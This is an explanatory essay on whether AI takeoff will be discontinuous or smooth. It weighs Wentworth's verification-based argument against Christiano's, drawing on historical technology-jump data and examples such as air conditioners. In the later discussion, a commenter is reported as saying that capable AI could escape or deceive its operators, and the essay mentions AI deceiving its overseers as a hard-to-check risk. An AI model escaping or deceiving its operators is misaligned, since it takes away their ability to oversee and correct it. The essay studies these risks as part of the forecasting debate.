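# Discontinuous or smooth AI takeoff: what easy algorithmic improvements imply

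## Takeoff, jumps and how to measure them

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If AI systems outperformed whole research institutes three years after matching a good human researcher, the takeoff would have lasted three years. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so forecasters argue from models, early trends and the history of other technologies.

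Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI takeoff will be discontinuous or smooth. In a *discontinuous* takeoff, capability jumps far above its earlier trend in a short time. In a *smooth* takeoff, there is no such jump, and each advance follows a slightly weaker one. Much of the disagreement is about software. The researcher John Wentworth expects a jump because he thinks existing programs have large, easy improvements that nobody has noticed. Others, including the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, think users and competitors find most such improvements early.

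### Compute, efficiency and checking

*Compute* is the amount of computation used to train, test or run an AI system. For example, 10,000 chips running for three months supply ten times the compute of 1,000 identical chips over the same period. A factor of ten is one *order of magnitude*, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define "effective compute" as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so ten times the compute with algorithms ten times as efficient counts as a hundredfold increase.

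The other pair of terms concerns how people find improvements. *Generation* is producing a solution, and *verification* is checking whether a proposed solution is good. Finding the two prime factors of a number several hundred digits long (generation) can be beyond any existing computer, but a laptop can instantly check two proposed factors by multiplying them (verification). The gap in difficulty is sometimes smaller. A reviewer may need as much skill to establish that an operating system has no security holes as the programmers needed to write it.

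### Speed and continuity

Forecasters long classified takeoffs by duration alone. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Later writers used "slow" to mean smooth, or without a jump. This has caused confusion ever since, because a smooth takeoff can still be over quickly.

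Two invented growth curves illustrate this. On both, 1 is AI's capability at the start, 100 is human level and 10,000 is "far beyond". On the smooth path, AI helps a little more with AI research each year, so capability doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on. On the other path, capability doubles every year except the sixth, when a single discovery raises it 32-fold.

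| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 | 40,320 |
| Path with a jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The smooth path reaches human level just before the end of year 4 and passes 10,000 about two and a half years later. The path with the jump reaches human level in its sixth year and passes 10,000 more than three years later, some time after year 9. So the smooth takeoff starts earlier and is shorter, and no year of it would have surprised anyone who had watched the year before.

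The numbers were chosen to produce this result. A bigger discovery in year 6 would take the second path past 10,000 at once, making its takeoff the shorter one, though it would still begin later. The example shows that a smooth takeoff isn't necessarily slow.

The blog Astral Codex Ten similarly notes that in its own sketches of the two scenarios, the smooth curve lies above the other at every point, because weaker AI systems have already been speeding up research. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the old vocabulary for the same reason, and its author weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average.

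A forecast by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how short a smooth takeoff might be. Astral Codex Ten reports that in his January 2023 model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Progress in the model is continuous and accelerates through a feedback loop in which better AI attracts investment and does more of the research.

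### A test based on world output

The two sides need a measure they can both check to settle whether a takeoff was smooth. Christiano proposed one in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses at length. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

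At growth of about 3 percent a year, near the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 24 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Suppose growth is 10, 18, 22 and 28 percent in four successive years, which slightly more than doubles output. If output doubles again in the fifth year, Christiano's prediction has come true, and the world had several years of extraordinary growth as warning. If growth instead stays at 3 percent until the year in which output doubles, the prediction has failed, and there was almost no warning in the growth figures.

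The test is convenient because economists already collect the figures it needs. But it measures AI only through its share of the economy, and a small sector can grow very fast without changing the total much. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI, a plain substitute for them, produces 0.1. If AI output grows fivefold every year, total output runs 100.1, 100.5, 102.5, 112.5, 162.5, 412.5. It more than doubles in the last year, after rising only 62 percent over the four years before. Christiano's prediction fails here, even though AI output grew at a steady rate throughout. With threefold growth instead, the same calculation puts the economy almost exactly on the boundary between meeting the prediction and failing it.

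The result also depends on how much AI complements human workers rather than replacing them, since complementing them raises total output sooner. An economy can therefore fail Christiano's test either because AI capability jumped or because a steady but very steep trend took a while to become visible.

### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts took a different approach and went looking for jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers wanted a base rate: how often does progress on some measure leap well ahead of its trend? For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project that the group last substantially updated in 2020, they expressed each jump as the number of years by which an advance arrived early. For a trend that had been rising in a straight line, the calculation is

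jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years elapsed.

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new device took it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. For a trend that had been growing by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it.

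Superconductors are a good example. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists have looked for ones that do so at higher temperatures. Mercury, the first, had to be cooled to about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years the record rose slowly to just under 30 kelvin, which seemed to be the limit under the leading theory. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 another that worked at 93.

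AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the earlier rate of progress as 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, a gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one, so the jump was equivalent to 140 years of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before.

Large jumps in technological progress are uncommon, but not so rare that forecasters can dismiss them. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends that they suspected contained jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large, robust jumps accounted for about 14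 percent of all progress in the average trend.

The causes that Grace suggests are more useful to the AI debate than the bare count. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could already reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909. But sixteen years of gains in speed appeared in the transatlantic record all at once, when an aircraft finally had the range to fly the roughly 1,600 miles of ocean non-stop. A person who tracked progress in aircraft rather than crossings could have seen the jump coming.

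Jumps also tended to come with a new rate of progress, as with superconductors. Of the 38 trends, 15 changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that still needs checking. She leaves open whether trends jump less when more people are working directly to push them up, which matters a good deal here.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the trend assumed before it. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But warship sizes in the preceding decades fit an accelerating curve better, and against that curve the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. AI forecasters likewise have to decide whether a sharp rise is a break from a steady trend or the continuation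 of an accelerating one.

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. The best chess program's rating rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two trends are weak evidence, and both predate today's large language models.

The ten-year threshold is also a poor fit for a fast-moving field. Where performance doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires an extra factor of about 1,000. The 32-fold leap in the invented curve above is a jump of only four years, too small for AI Impacts to have listed, though few people living through it would have called it smooth. Measuring jumps in years of progress works well enough for AI, but the ten-year cut-off is better suited to bridges and ships.

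### Which quantity jumps

Applying the years measure to AI requires a score that stays meaningful as systems improve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they can no longer measure further improvement. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and gives a model a higher score for doing well on the harder ones.

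The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a jump of ten years' progress would add 140 points at once, seven times the gap between those two models.

An index can rise steadily while scores on one benchmark jump, and the reverse can also happen. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. Where the curve is steep, a model that gains a few index points goes from failing most of the problems to solving most of them, so someone who follows only that benchmark sees a jump.

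Nuclear weapons show how much the size of a jump depends on the quantity measured. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power, doubling about once every 500 years. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a further eleven doublings that would have taken some 5,500 years at the earlier rate. Using fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump was equivalent to around 7,000 years of progress.

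The same bombs were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. An early one cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 prices, excluding development costs, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. AI Impacts warns that the comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive material, not a finished bomb. Still, the trend through 1945 looks quite different when measured by destruction per aircraft than by destruction per dollar.

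AI has its own version of this problem, because algorithmic efficiency, capability and economic effect are separate quantities. If a laboratory learns to train its current model with a tenth of the compute, efficiency rises tenfold, but the model is no more capable than before. If the laboratory uses the savings for a run with ten times the effective compute, capability rises by whatever a tenfold increase produces, which may be no more than its rivals would have gained from new chips a year or two later. Many efficiency gains also affect only part of the training process. For example, doubling the speed of a routine that takes up 5 percent of a training run shortens the run by 2.5 percent.

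The economic effect of an AI system also depends on whether firms can put it to work, and thresholds like the one in transatlantic flight may matter here. A small gain in reliability could mean that a company no longer needs an employee to check the system's output. Revenue might then jump in a year when efficiency and the capabilities index grew at their usual rates.

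## Wentworth's argument: hard-to-check software leaves large gains for AI

John Wentworth expects algorithmic efficiency to rise very steeply once AI systems design algorithms better than people do. He explained why in June 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He uses "delta" to mean a small difference between two people's beliefs that accounts for most of their larger disagreements. He compares it to two computer programs that are identical except for one setting and so give different results in many places.

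His best guess is that he and Paul Christiano differ over how easy verification is. Wentworth thinks that people usually struggle to tell a good product or solution from a bad one, and he believes Christiano thinks they usually manage it. Most of the post concerns what follows for delegating work to AI. The part about takeoff takes up one paragraph, which builds on an earlier passage about household goods. Together they give an argument in five steps:

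1. Buyers cannot see most of the flaws in what they buy, because they don't know what to look for.
2. Producers therefore gain nothing by fixing those flaws, even where buyers would gladly have paid for the improvement.
3. As a result, the world is full of *low-hanging fruit*: improvements that would be cheap to make but that nobody has made. Software and algorithms are no exception.
4. Shortly after AI systems can develop, analyse and code numerical algorithms better than people, and without their help, AI's algorithmic efficiency rises by several orders of magnitude.
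5. A gain of that size in a short time makes takeoff relatively discontinuous.

Numerical algorithms are procedures for calculating with numbers. Training a neural network consists largely of such calculations, especially multiplying large tables of numbers, so better algorithms could make AI much cheaper to build.

Wentworth can see why someone who rejects the first step would expect a smooth takeoff. If users can easily tell that a software library (a collection of ready-made code) is bad, they stop using it, which leaves few easy gains for AI.

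Wentworth's estimate of several orders of magnitude excludes gains from a new paradigm, meaning a different basic way of building AI. He thinks AI systems that do AI research will probably move the field to one as well. A commenter under the companion post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, apparently Wentworth himself, gives a median expectation of roughly one more change as large as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) before the systems that take off. A new paradigm could cause a jump even if Christiano is right about checking, because that jump would not require a stock of neglected improvements in existing software.

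Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano is right about checking at approximately zero. When a commenter objected that the post gave far too little evidence for such confidence, he replied that its purpose had not been to convince people. He thinks the claim is testable, but testing it would take a lot of work, because it implies only weak predictions about many things, and someone would have to research many of them in depth.

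### The single-hose air conditioner

Wentworth first draws evidence from ordinary purchases in his house, such as his keyboard, monitor, water bottle and refrigerator. He says that if he researched one at random, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. For a detailed example, he points to his long debate with Christiano about single-hose portable air conditioners.

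A portable air conditioner stands in the room it cools. It chills the room's air with a cold coil and moves the heat to a hot coil. A fan then blows air over the hot coil and out of the window through a hose. A single-hose unit takes that air from the room, so the same amount must come in through gaps around doors and windows, and on a hot day much of it is hot outdoor air. A two-hose unit avoids this by drawing the air for its hot coil from outside.

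Some invented figures give an idea of the loss. A unit removes 3 kilowatts of heat from the room's air and blows 0.12 kilograms of air a second out of the window. It takes about 1 kilojoule to warm a kilogram of air by one degree Celsius. If the temperature is 35 degrees outdoors and 25 indoors, and all the replacement air comes from outdoors, that air brings in

0.12 × 1 × 10 = 1.2 kilowatts of heat.

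The unit then provides 1.8 kilowatts of useful cooling, 40 percent less than it appears to. At 30 degrees outdoors, the loss is 0.6 kilowatts, or 20 percent.

An owner has little chance of noticing this. The air from the vent feels cold with either design. When the owner first switches the unit on, the room is about as hot as it is outside, so the incoming air doesn't warm it yet. Later the room does get cooler, and the owner, who has no two-hose unit for comparison, compares it with a room without air conditioning. Satisfied owners then write good reviews for the next buyers to read.

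An energy rating, which Wentworth and Christiano discussed at length in a side discussion of their debate, could in principle solve the problem, because a testing laboratory can measure what a buyer can't. But a rating's usefulness depends on what the testers count. If they measure only the heat removed at the cold coil, the unit in the example scores 3 kilowatts in any weather and looks as good as a two-hose model. If they subtract the heat that leaks in, it scores 1.8 or 2.4 kilowatts, depending on the outdoor temperature they choose. With a rating, a few experts do the checking instead of millions of buyers, but the buyers then have to trust or understand the experts' choices.

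The physics alone doesn't prove that the market has failed. A single-hose unit is simpler to build and to fit in a window, and room air cools its hot coil slightly better than hotter outdoor air would. Someone who needs it for five evenings a year may reasonably prefer the simpler machine. Wentworth's second step requires that many buyers would pay for the extra hose if they understood the loss.

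A commenter under Wentworth's post, discussing what it means to call a product bad, argued that anyone could find a way to improve almost anything with enough research, but that a buyer can spend only a tiny fraction of that effort on each purchase. When the commenter had studied popular products, they had usually found clever features rather than flaws. A flaw that takes a specialist six months to find is hardly low-hanging fruit for humans, but it may become so for AI systems if they can do six months' worth of study for a few dollars. Cheaper research could therefore make many improvements worthwhile that people previously had good reason to ignore.

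### From chairs to training runs

Other commenters doubted that household goods are hard to check. One pointed out that anybody can tell whether a chair is comfortable, a bottle leaks or a pepper grinder grinds pepper, without being able to make any of them. Wentworth replied that he had often got a sore neck at work because his chair and screen were badly positioned, but he adjusted to the awkward angle without noticing, and the pain came only much later. He claimed more generally that buyers can get whatever they can easily check, which seldom covers everything they care about.

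Algorithmic efficiency seems easy to check, more like the leaking bottle than the sore neck. A programmer can time two versions of a program on the same computer with a few test cases, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. To this extent, Wentworth's household examples are a poor guide to the speed of software.

But users can only time programs that already exist. If a calculation takes ten minutes and nobody has ever written a faster program for it, the user can't tell whether the best possible program would take nine minutes or nine seconds. Similarly, the owner of the air conditioner can read the thermometer but doesn't know what the other design would have achieved. So even when an improvement would be easy to verify once somebody offered it, it can be very hard to notice beforehand that it is missing.

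The second step also changes when the product is an AI training method. The maker of an air conditioner doesn't pay its customers' electricity bills, but an AI laboratory that trains its own model pays for any computing it wastes. It also employs the engineers who could reduce the waste, and it doesn't need to persuade an ignorant buyer that the saving is real. Poor incentives may still explain the neglect of software that a company sells to others, or of free software that nobody in particular maintains. They explain much less about the training code on which a laboratory spends most of its money. Wentworth needs another reason why large gains should remain in that code.

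### Engineers who know their software is bad

One commenter on the post suggested that Wentworth overestimated the average buyer. The commenter thought that most people would fail to see how a product could be better even after studying it closely, and that Wentworth succeeds only because he is cleverer than many of the engineers who designed it. Wentworth partly agreed about the average person but defended the engineers. He guessed that an average engineer could see plenty of room for improvement within their own specialty, and said that the people who design these products often know they are making compromises that an informed customer would reject. He blamed dysfunctional organisations and economic pressure. He said that most of the software engineers he knows at large technology companies freely admit that their software is terrible and can explain in detail which incentives keep it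 that way.

The first step still holds despite this remark, because it is about buyers. A company whose engineers know about a flaw still gains little from fixing it if customers can't tell. The remark also makes the second step more convincing, since it describes people who could fix the flaw but get no reward for doing so.

The problem is in the fourth step. If ordinary engineers can already see the improvements, making them doesn't require an AI system that is better than people at designing algorithms. A weaker and cheaper system could make the same improvements earlier, as long as somebody asked it to. And if managers are the obstacle, they may assign a brilliant AI programmer to new features, just as they did with human programmers. Neither possibility suggests a sudden gain when AI overtakes the best human programmers.

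The remark is also vague about what is wrong with the software. Engineers may call a program terrible because it is full of bugs or hard to modify, even though it runs fast enough. Only wasted computation counts towards the forecast, and we would need measurements to know how much of it ordinary programs contain.

### How much better the first AI systems are

The commenter who asked what "bad" means also questioned whether neglected improvements imply a sudden gain. They thought the forecast depends mainly on how much better early AI systems will be than the people who now write algorithms, and only slightly on whether checking work is easier than producing it.

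The argument has a serious gap, because an AI system slightly better than the best human programmers should find only slightly more improvements than they have. For its arrival to raise efficiency a hundredfold, at least one further thing must be true. Many improvements might lie just beyond human ability, so that a small increase in skill uncovers them. The system might go from slightly better to far better within months. Or a laboratory might run so many copies, so cheaply, that it could find improvements human programmers never had time to look for. All three are possible, but none follows from the fact that buyers can't judge the quality of products such as air conditioners.

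The same commenter expected weaker AI systems to make many of these improvements first, and thought they might already have begun. Wentworth places the gain shortly after AI can do the work autonomously and better than people. But long before then, an engineer can ask an AI assistant to speed up a program and test the result. Each improvement found this way leaves less for later, better systems to find. If assistants improve gradually, a large stock of easy gains raises efficiency over several years, and the total gain may be just as big without any jump.

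Wentworth could answer that weaker systems will find only the most obvious gains. A program that searches for small changes might make existing code 20 percent faster but never discover a very different method that would make it fifty times faster. The size of the gains that weaker systems miss is therefore one of the main things the two sides need to know.

Another commenter asked whether the jump would come before or after people lose control of AI. The commenter expected human-led research, with some help from weaker AI, to be enough to produce systems that people can't control, and thought any AI able to run the research itself could already escape or deceive its operators fairly easily. If so, a discontinuity might still happen, but too late to affect the decisions that forecasters most want to inform.

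### Whether Christiano holds the view that Wentworth gives him

Wentworth presents his account of Christiano's views as a guess, and says he isn't trying to describe them in terms Christiano would accept. Several commenters thought the guess was wrong.

The most specific objection was that the post confuses "verification is easier than generation", which Christiano has sometimes said, with the much stronger claim that verification is easy. The first can be true even when both tasks are very hard. An expert might need a week to judge a refrigerator design and a year to produce an equally good one, so verification would be easier than generation but not easy. The commenter who drew this distinction didn't much care whether refrigerators have hidden flaws, unless designing a better refrigerator from scratch was also easier than noticing what was wrong with the old one.

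The two claims also have different consequences for takeoff. If checking is easy in absolute terms, users soon adopt any better program. But if checking is merely easier than producing, there may be many excellent programs that nobody has managed to write, though everyone would recognise them at once. The prime factors of a very large number are an extreme example of something hard to find but easy to check. An AI system that suddenly became able to write these missing programs would cause the kind of jump Wentworth expects. So a person can accept Christiano's slogan and still predict a discontinuous takeoff.

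The slogan has exceptions. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives one from the theory of computation. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial (a single line that prints a word is enough), but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The post concludes that the slogan holds among problems whose solutions are easy to check, and describes this as a much less impressive claim.

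Some readers of Wentworth's later post thought such theorems had little to do with the dispute. One of them argued that people fail to choose the best refrigerator because nobody can write down a precise test for "best refrigerator", not because they lack computing power. Software speed is different because the test is easy to state. The faster program must produce the same outputs in less time.

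Another commenter said that the post doesn't describe Christiano well, and that Christiano doesn't believe verification is generally easy. The commenter thought Christiano was good at hiring, for example, partly because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone does their job well. The commenter also accused Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify while relying on the much stronger claim that most important ones are.

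Wentworth denied this. He argued that if people must be sure of even one hard-to-check property of an AI system to survive, such as whether it is deceiving them, that property alone is enough to block the plan of leaving safety research to AI. Whatever its merits for safety, this answer doesn't help the forecast about takeoff, because a single undetected inefficiency wastes only a little electricity. To get several orders of magnitude of improvement, Wentworth needs neglected gains that are large or numerous, so he does need something like the bolder claim.

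Wentworth traces both Christiano's expectation of a smooth takeoff and his confidence in delegation to a belief about checking. The commenter who separated the two claims instead assumes that there will be no very large discontinuity, and argues for delegation directly from that assumption. People can use AI systems twice as clever as they are to help with systems four times as clever, provided that the intermediate systems exist and are trustworthy. Christiano's reasons for expecting smooth progress would then have to come from something other than the belief about checking, and not all of them depend on software users being good at noticing flaws.

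Christiano didn't reply, which one critic regretted. Another commenter said that Christiano had withdrawn from public debate about AI safety after he began working for the US government, so his published writings may not reflect his current opinions.

### Why a gain may lie untaken

Wentworth attributes most of the world's neglected improvements to poor checking. But people may neglect an improvement for at least three reasons, and progress in AI would affect each differently.

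Sometimes a faster method is possible, but no engineer has thought of it or has any particular reason to look for it. Progress in these cases is limited by a lack of better ideas. AI systems no more inventive than people would help only by trying more things, but more inventive systems might find many improvements quickly. Wentworth's forecast is most plausible if large gains of this kind exist in AI training.

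Other gains are visible but not worth an engineer's time. For example, a program might use $4,000 worth of computing a year, and an engineer might be able to halve that with two weeks' work, at a cost of $10,000. If the company expects to replace the program after three years, the change would save only $6,000. An AI system that could do the same work for $100 would recover that cost in less than three weeks. AI systems this cheap could make a large number of such improvements without being cleverer than the engineers.

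Most of those improvements would be outside the programs that matter for takeoff. On a training run that costs $500 million, a 1 percent saving is worth $5 million, enough to pay for many weeks of engineering. Improvements too small to repay an engineer's time should therefore be mostly in minor programs that do little computing. Laboratories may still miss some worthwhile savings in training, because few people can do this work and they will pursue the 5 percent savings first. A hundred neglected improvements of 1 percent each, compounded, would make training 2.7 times as efficient, and a hundredfold gain would take about 460 of them.

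In the remaining cases, somebody has the idea but can't tell whether it works without an expensive experiment. A change to a training method may help a small model but harm a large one, so the laboratory has to train a large one to find out. Suppose each trial costs $1 million, one idea in 20 succeeds, and a success saves $10 million. The laboratory would spend an average of $20 million per success, so it sensibly doesn't test the ideas. Employing a thousand AI researchers to produce more ideas of the same quality wouldn't make the trials worthwhile. If the researchers' judgement were good enough for one idea in five to succeed, the cost per success would fall to $5 million and the trials would become worthwhile, but somebody would still have to run them.

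Commenters under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* disagreed about how often research has this problem. One commenter could think of hardly any technical research tasks that take months or years to verify, and gave the example of tests that check code within moments. Another replied with inventions that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and a way of making computer chips on sapphire. The problems with some of these took decades to emerge.

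Even a finished experiment may not show which idea caused the improvement. In an example from the same discussion, a hundred workers build a product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. When it fails, the worker who made one connector doesn't know whether the connector was at fault, and finding out would be an expensive project in itself. A laboratory that changes twenty things between two large training runs has much the same problem.

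### Checking cuts both ways

Wentworth argues that poor checking makes a discontinuous takeoff more likely because it leaves easy improvements for AI to find. But AI systems also need to check their work. If people can't tell whether a new training method is better without a large training run, an AI doing the research probably can't either, at least until it understands training well enough to predict the result. Until then, the difficulty that kept people from finding the improvement also slows AI down.

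Where software is easy to check, engineers have had ample opportunity to improve it, so smaller gains should remain. But an AI system can find those gains very quickly, because it can write ten thousand versions of a program, time them all overnight and keep the fastest without relying on human judgment.

How hard a gain is to find also matters. An improvement that is easy to check may still be available because no one has been able to produce it.

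| Kind of gain | How much people have probably left | How fast AI could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, easy to find | Little in heavily used programs, more in minor ones | Almost at once, even with fairly weak AI |
| Easy to check, hard to find | Unknown, possibly a lot | Quickly, once AI is able to find it |
| Hard to check | Probably a lot | Slowly, at the pace of the experiments |

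Gains that are hard to find but easy to check offer the best chance of a sudden jump. Once AI can find them, nothing else holds them back, and nobody can estimate in advance how large they are in total. This is a little awkward for Wentworth, whose argument starts from the difficulty of checking. It is also a little awkward for his opponents, because the ease of checking they point to would let AI make gains quickly.

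Efficiency would still jump only if the ability arrived suddenly. Automatic tests help weak AI systems as well as strong ones, because a poor programmer with ten thousand attempts will sometimes succeed by luck, and the test identifies the successful attempt. If hard-to-find improvements vary in difficulty, successive systems will find the easier ones first and efficiency will climb gradually. A jump would require a great many of them to be just slightly too difficult for earlier systems.

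Gains that are hard to check could also produce a rapid rise if AI systems predicted experimental results so well that they needed to run far fewer experiments. A laboratory might then work through a years-long backlog of doubtful ideas. Predicting results is a different skill from writing fast code, and the laboratory would need to see some predictions succeed before it risked a large training run on another.

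Few real improvements fit into just one row. Timing a new program is easy, but somebody must also make sure that it gives the right answer for inputs that nobody tested. In another example from the discussion, a customer who buys code from a contractor can run it straight away but may struggle to find out whether it does everything they wanted. Comparing a new matrix multiplication routine with an older, slower one is mostly enough to check that it works. With a new way of training models, speed is easy to measure, but the laboratory also has to find out whether the finished model is any worse at things its benchmarks don't cover.

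## Christiano's reasons for expecting smooth progress

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano expects a smooth takeoff because he thinks checking is easy. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano starts instead from the claim that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI system, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one will already change the world almost as much.

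Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a sudden and probably fatal takeoff, disagrees with nearly all of the essay. He went through it passage by passage, then debated it with Christiano in an online chat in September 2021, but neither persuaded the other. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

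### A weaker version comes first

Christiano argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train a less powerful one that would still transform it. That earlier investor would have made enormous profits for six months, so Christiano thinks somebody would almost certainly have done it.

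Suppose a $10 billion training run would produce a system able to make AI software 100 times as efficient. If Christiano is right, a $5 billion run six months earlier might have produced a system that could make it 30 times as efficient, and a $2.5 billion run six months before that might have produced one that could make it 10 times as efficient. Each owner uses its system straight away, so by the time the $10 billion system is ready, only about a threefold improvement is left. Efficiency still rises a hundredfold, but in several steps.

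This argument works only if many people are trying to improve AI. Christiano expects investors to see powerful AI coming and to spend accordingly. In 2021 he estimated that AI research spending was around $10 billion a year and guessed that it would reach trillions. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had already looked hard for improvements.

Christiano does expect easy improvements to remain where few people have looked. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, improved very quickly on earlier programs. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky a few days after the first debate, he attributed this speed to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. Individual programmers had written the best programs until a large laboratory took over. Even so, Christiano thought the jump equalled only a few years of earlier progress.

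So Christiano can agree with Wentworth that the world is full of neglected improvements. His argument requires only that few large ones remain in the software on which AI laboratories spend most of their money.

### Help before replacement

AI systems will also assist researchers long before they can replace them. Astral Codex Ten describes a likely sequence in which coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex speed up AI research a little, later systems that predict good training settings speed it up more, and nearly human-level systems eventually do most of the work.

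Christiano measures this help by its effect on the whole field, including delays. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments, an AI system that doubles their coding speed raises their output by only a third. But he expects AI to eventually double the field's overall rate of progress. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three months.

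If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into two years. Christiano is therefore forecasting extremely fast progress. But research would be two times and then four times faster before it was a thousand times faster, and the systems behind the early doublings would already be collecting easy gains. He asked Yudkowsky why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was improving about as fast as they were.

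A jump might still come at the end. If AI does 95 percent of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job goes twenty times as fast as before, and removing the people lifts that limit. Christiano expects removing people to speed up the work less than in this example. A laboratory in a hurry would hand over the remaining 5 percent as soon as AI could do it tolerably well, so people would stay only where they still improved the result a little. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how computers replaced people at Go, or how cars replaced horses.

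### Which steps depend on checking

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano took Yudkowsky to be claiming that people couldn't check an AI system's contributions to safety research. Christiano thought this was probably wrong, because verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. When a reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields, he answered that he thought verification was that much easier nearly all the time, but that he had worked in only a few fields himself.

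This is still only a comparison with generation, and most of his case for smooth progress doesn't need it, as the table shows.

| Step in the argument | What somebody has to judge | Dependence on easy checking |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker version is possible and cheaper | Nothing | None |
| Companies invest in it early | Which kinds of research will pay | Little, but good forecasts are essential |
| It earns money | Whether it is worth its price | Some, since customers must notice a benefit |
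| Its developer takes the easiest gains in efficiency | Training costs and test scores | Some, but only the developer has to check |
| AI speeds up research before it can work alone | Whether the AI's work is good | Heavy |

A laboratory pays for its own training runs, so it benefits from a gain in efficiency even if its customers don't notice. If it wastes half its chips, a rival with the same budget and no waste can train a model with twice the effective compute. This competition may be enough to support Christiano's argument for gains that laboratories can measure cheaply, but it helps less where a single trial costs millions.

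Competition can also be slow. In the 2021 debate, Christiano said that Nvidia was selling its graphics chips, which most AI developers use, at about ten times what they would cost without its lead. He expected rivals to reduce this margin. He had bet on this the year before by moving money from Nvidia to other semiconductor companies, but Nvidia's shares rose 70 percent and the others rose 50. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder. His explanation was that Nvidia had sold too few chips for its lead to be worth much to anyone else. Still, the margin had lasted for years even though it was easy to see.

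Christiano's argument depends on researchers being good at checking, most of all in the last row of the table. Suppose an AI assistant proposes changes to a training program, one in ten is an improvement, and a researcher needs half a day to check each. Finding an improvement this way takes five days on average, so a researcher who can find one alone in four days won't use the assistant. If a later version is right one time in five, finding an improvement takes two and a half days, and the researcher starts using the assistant.

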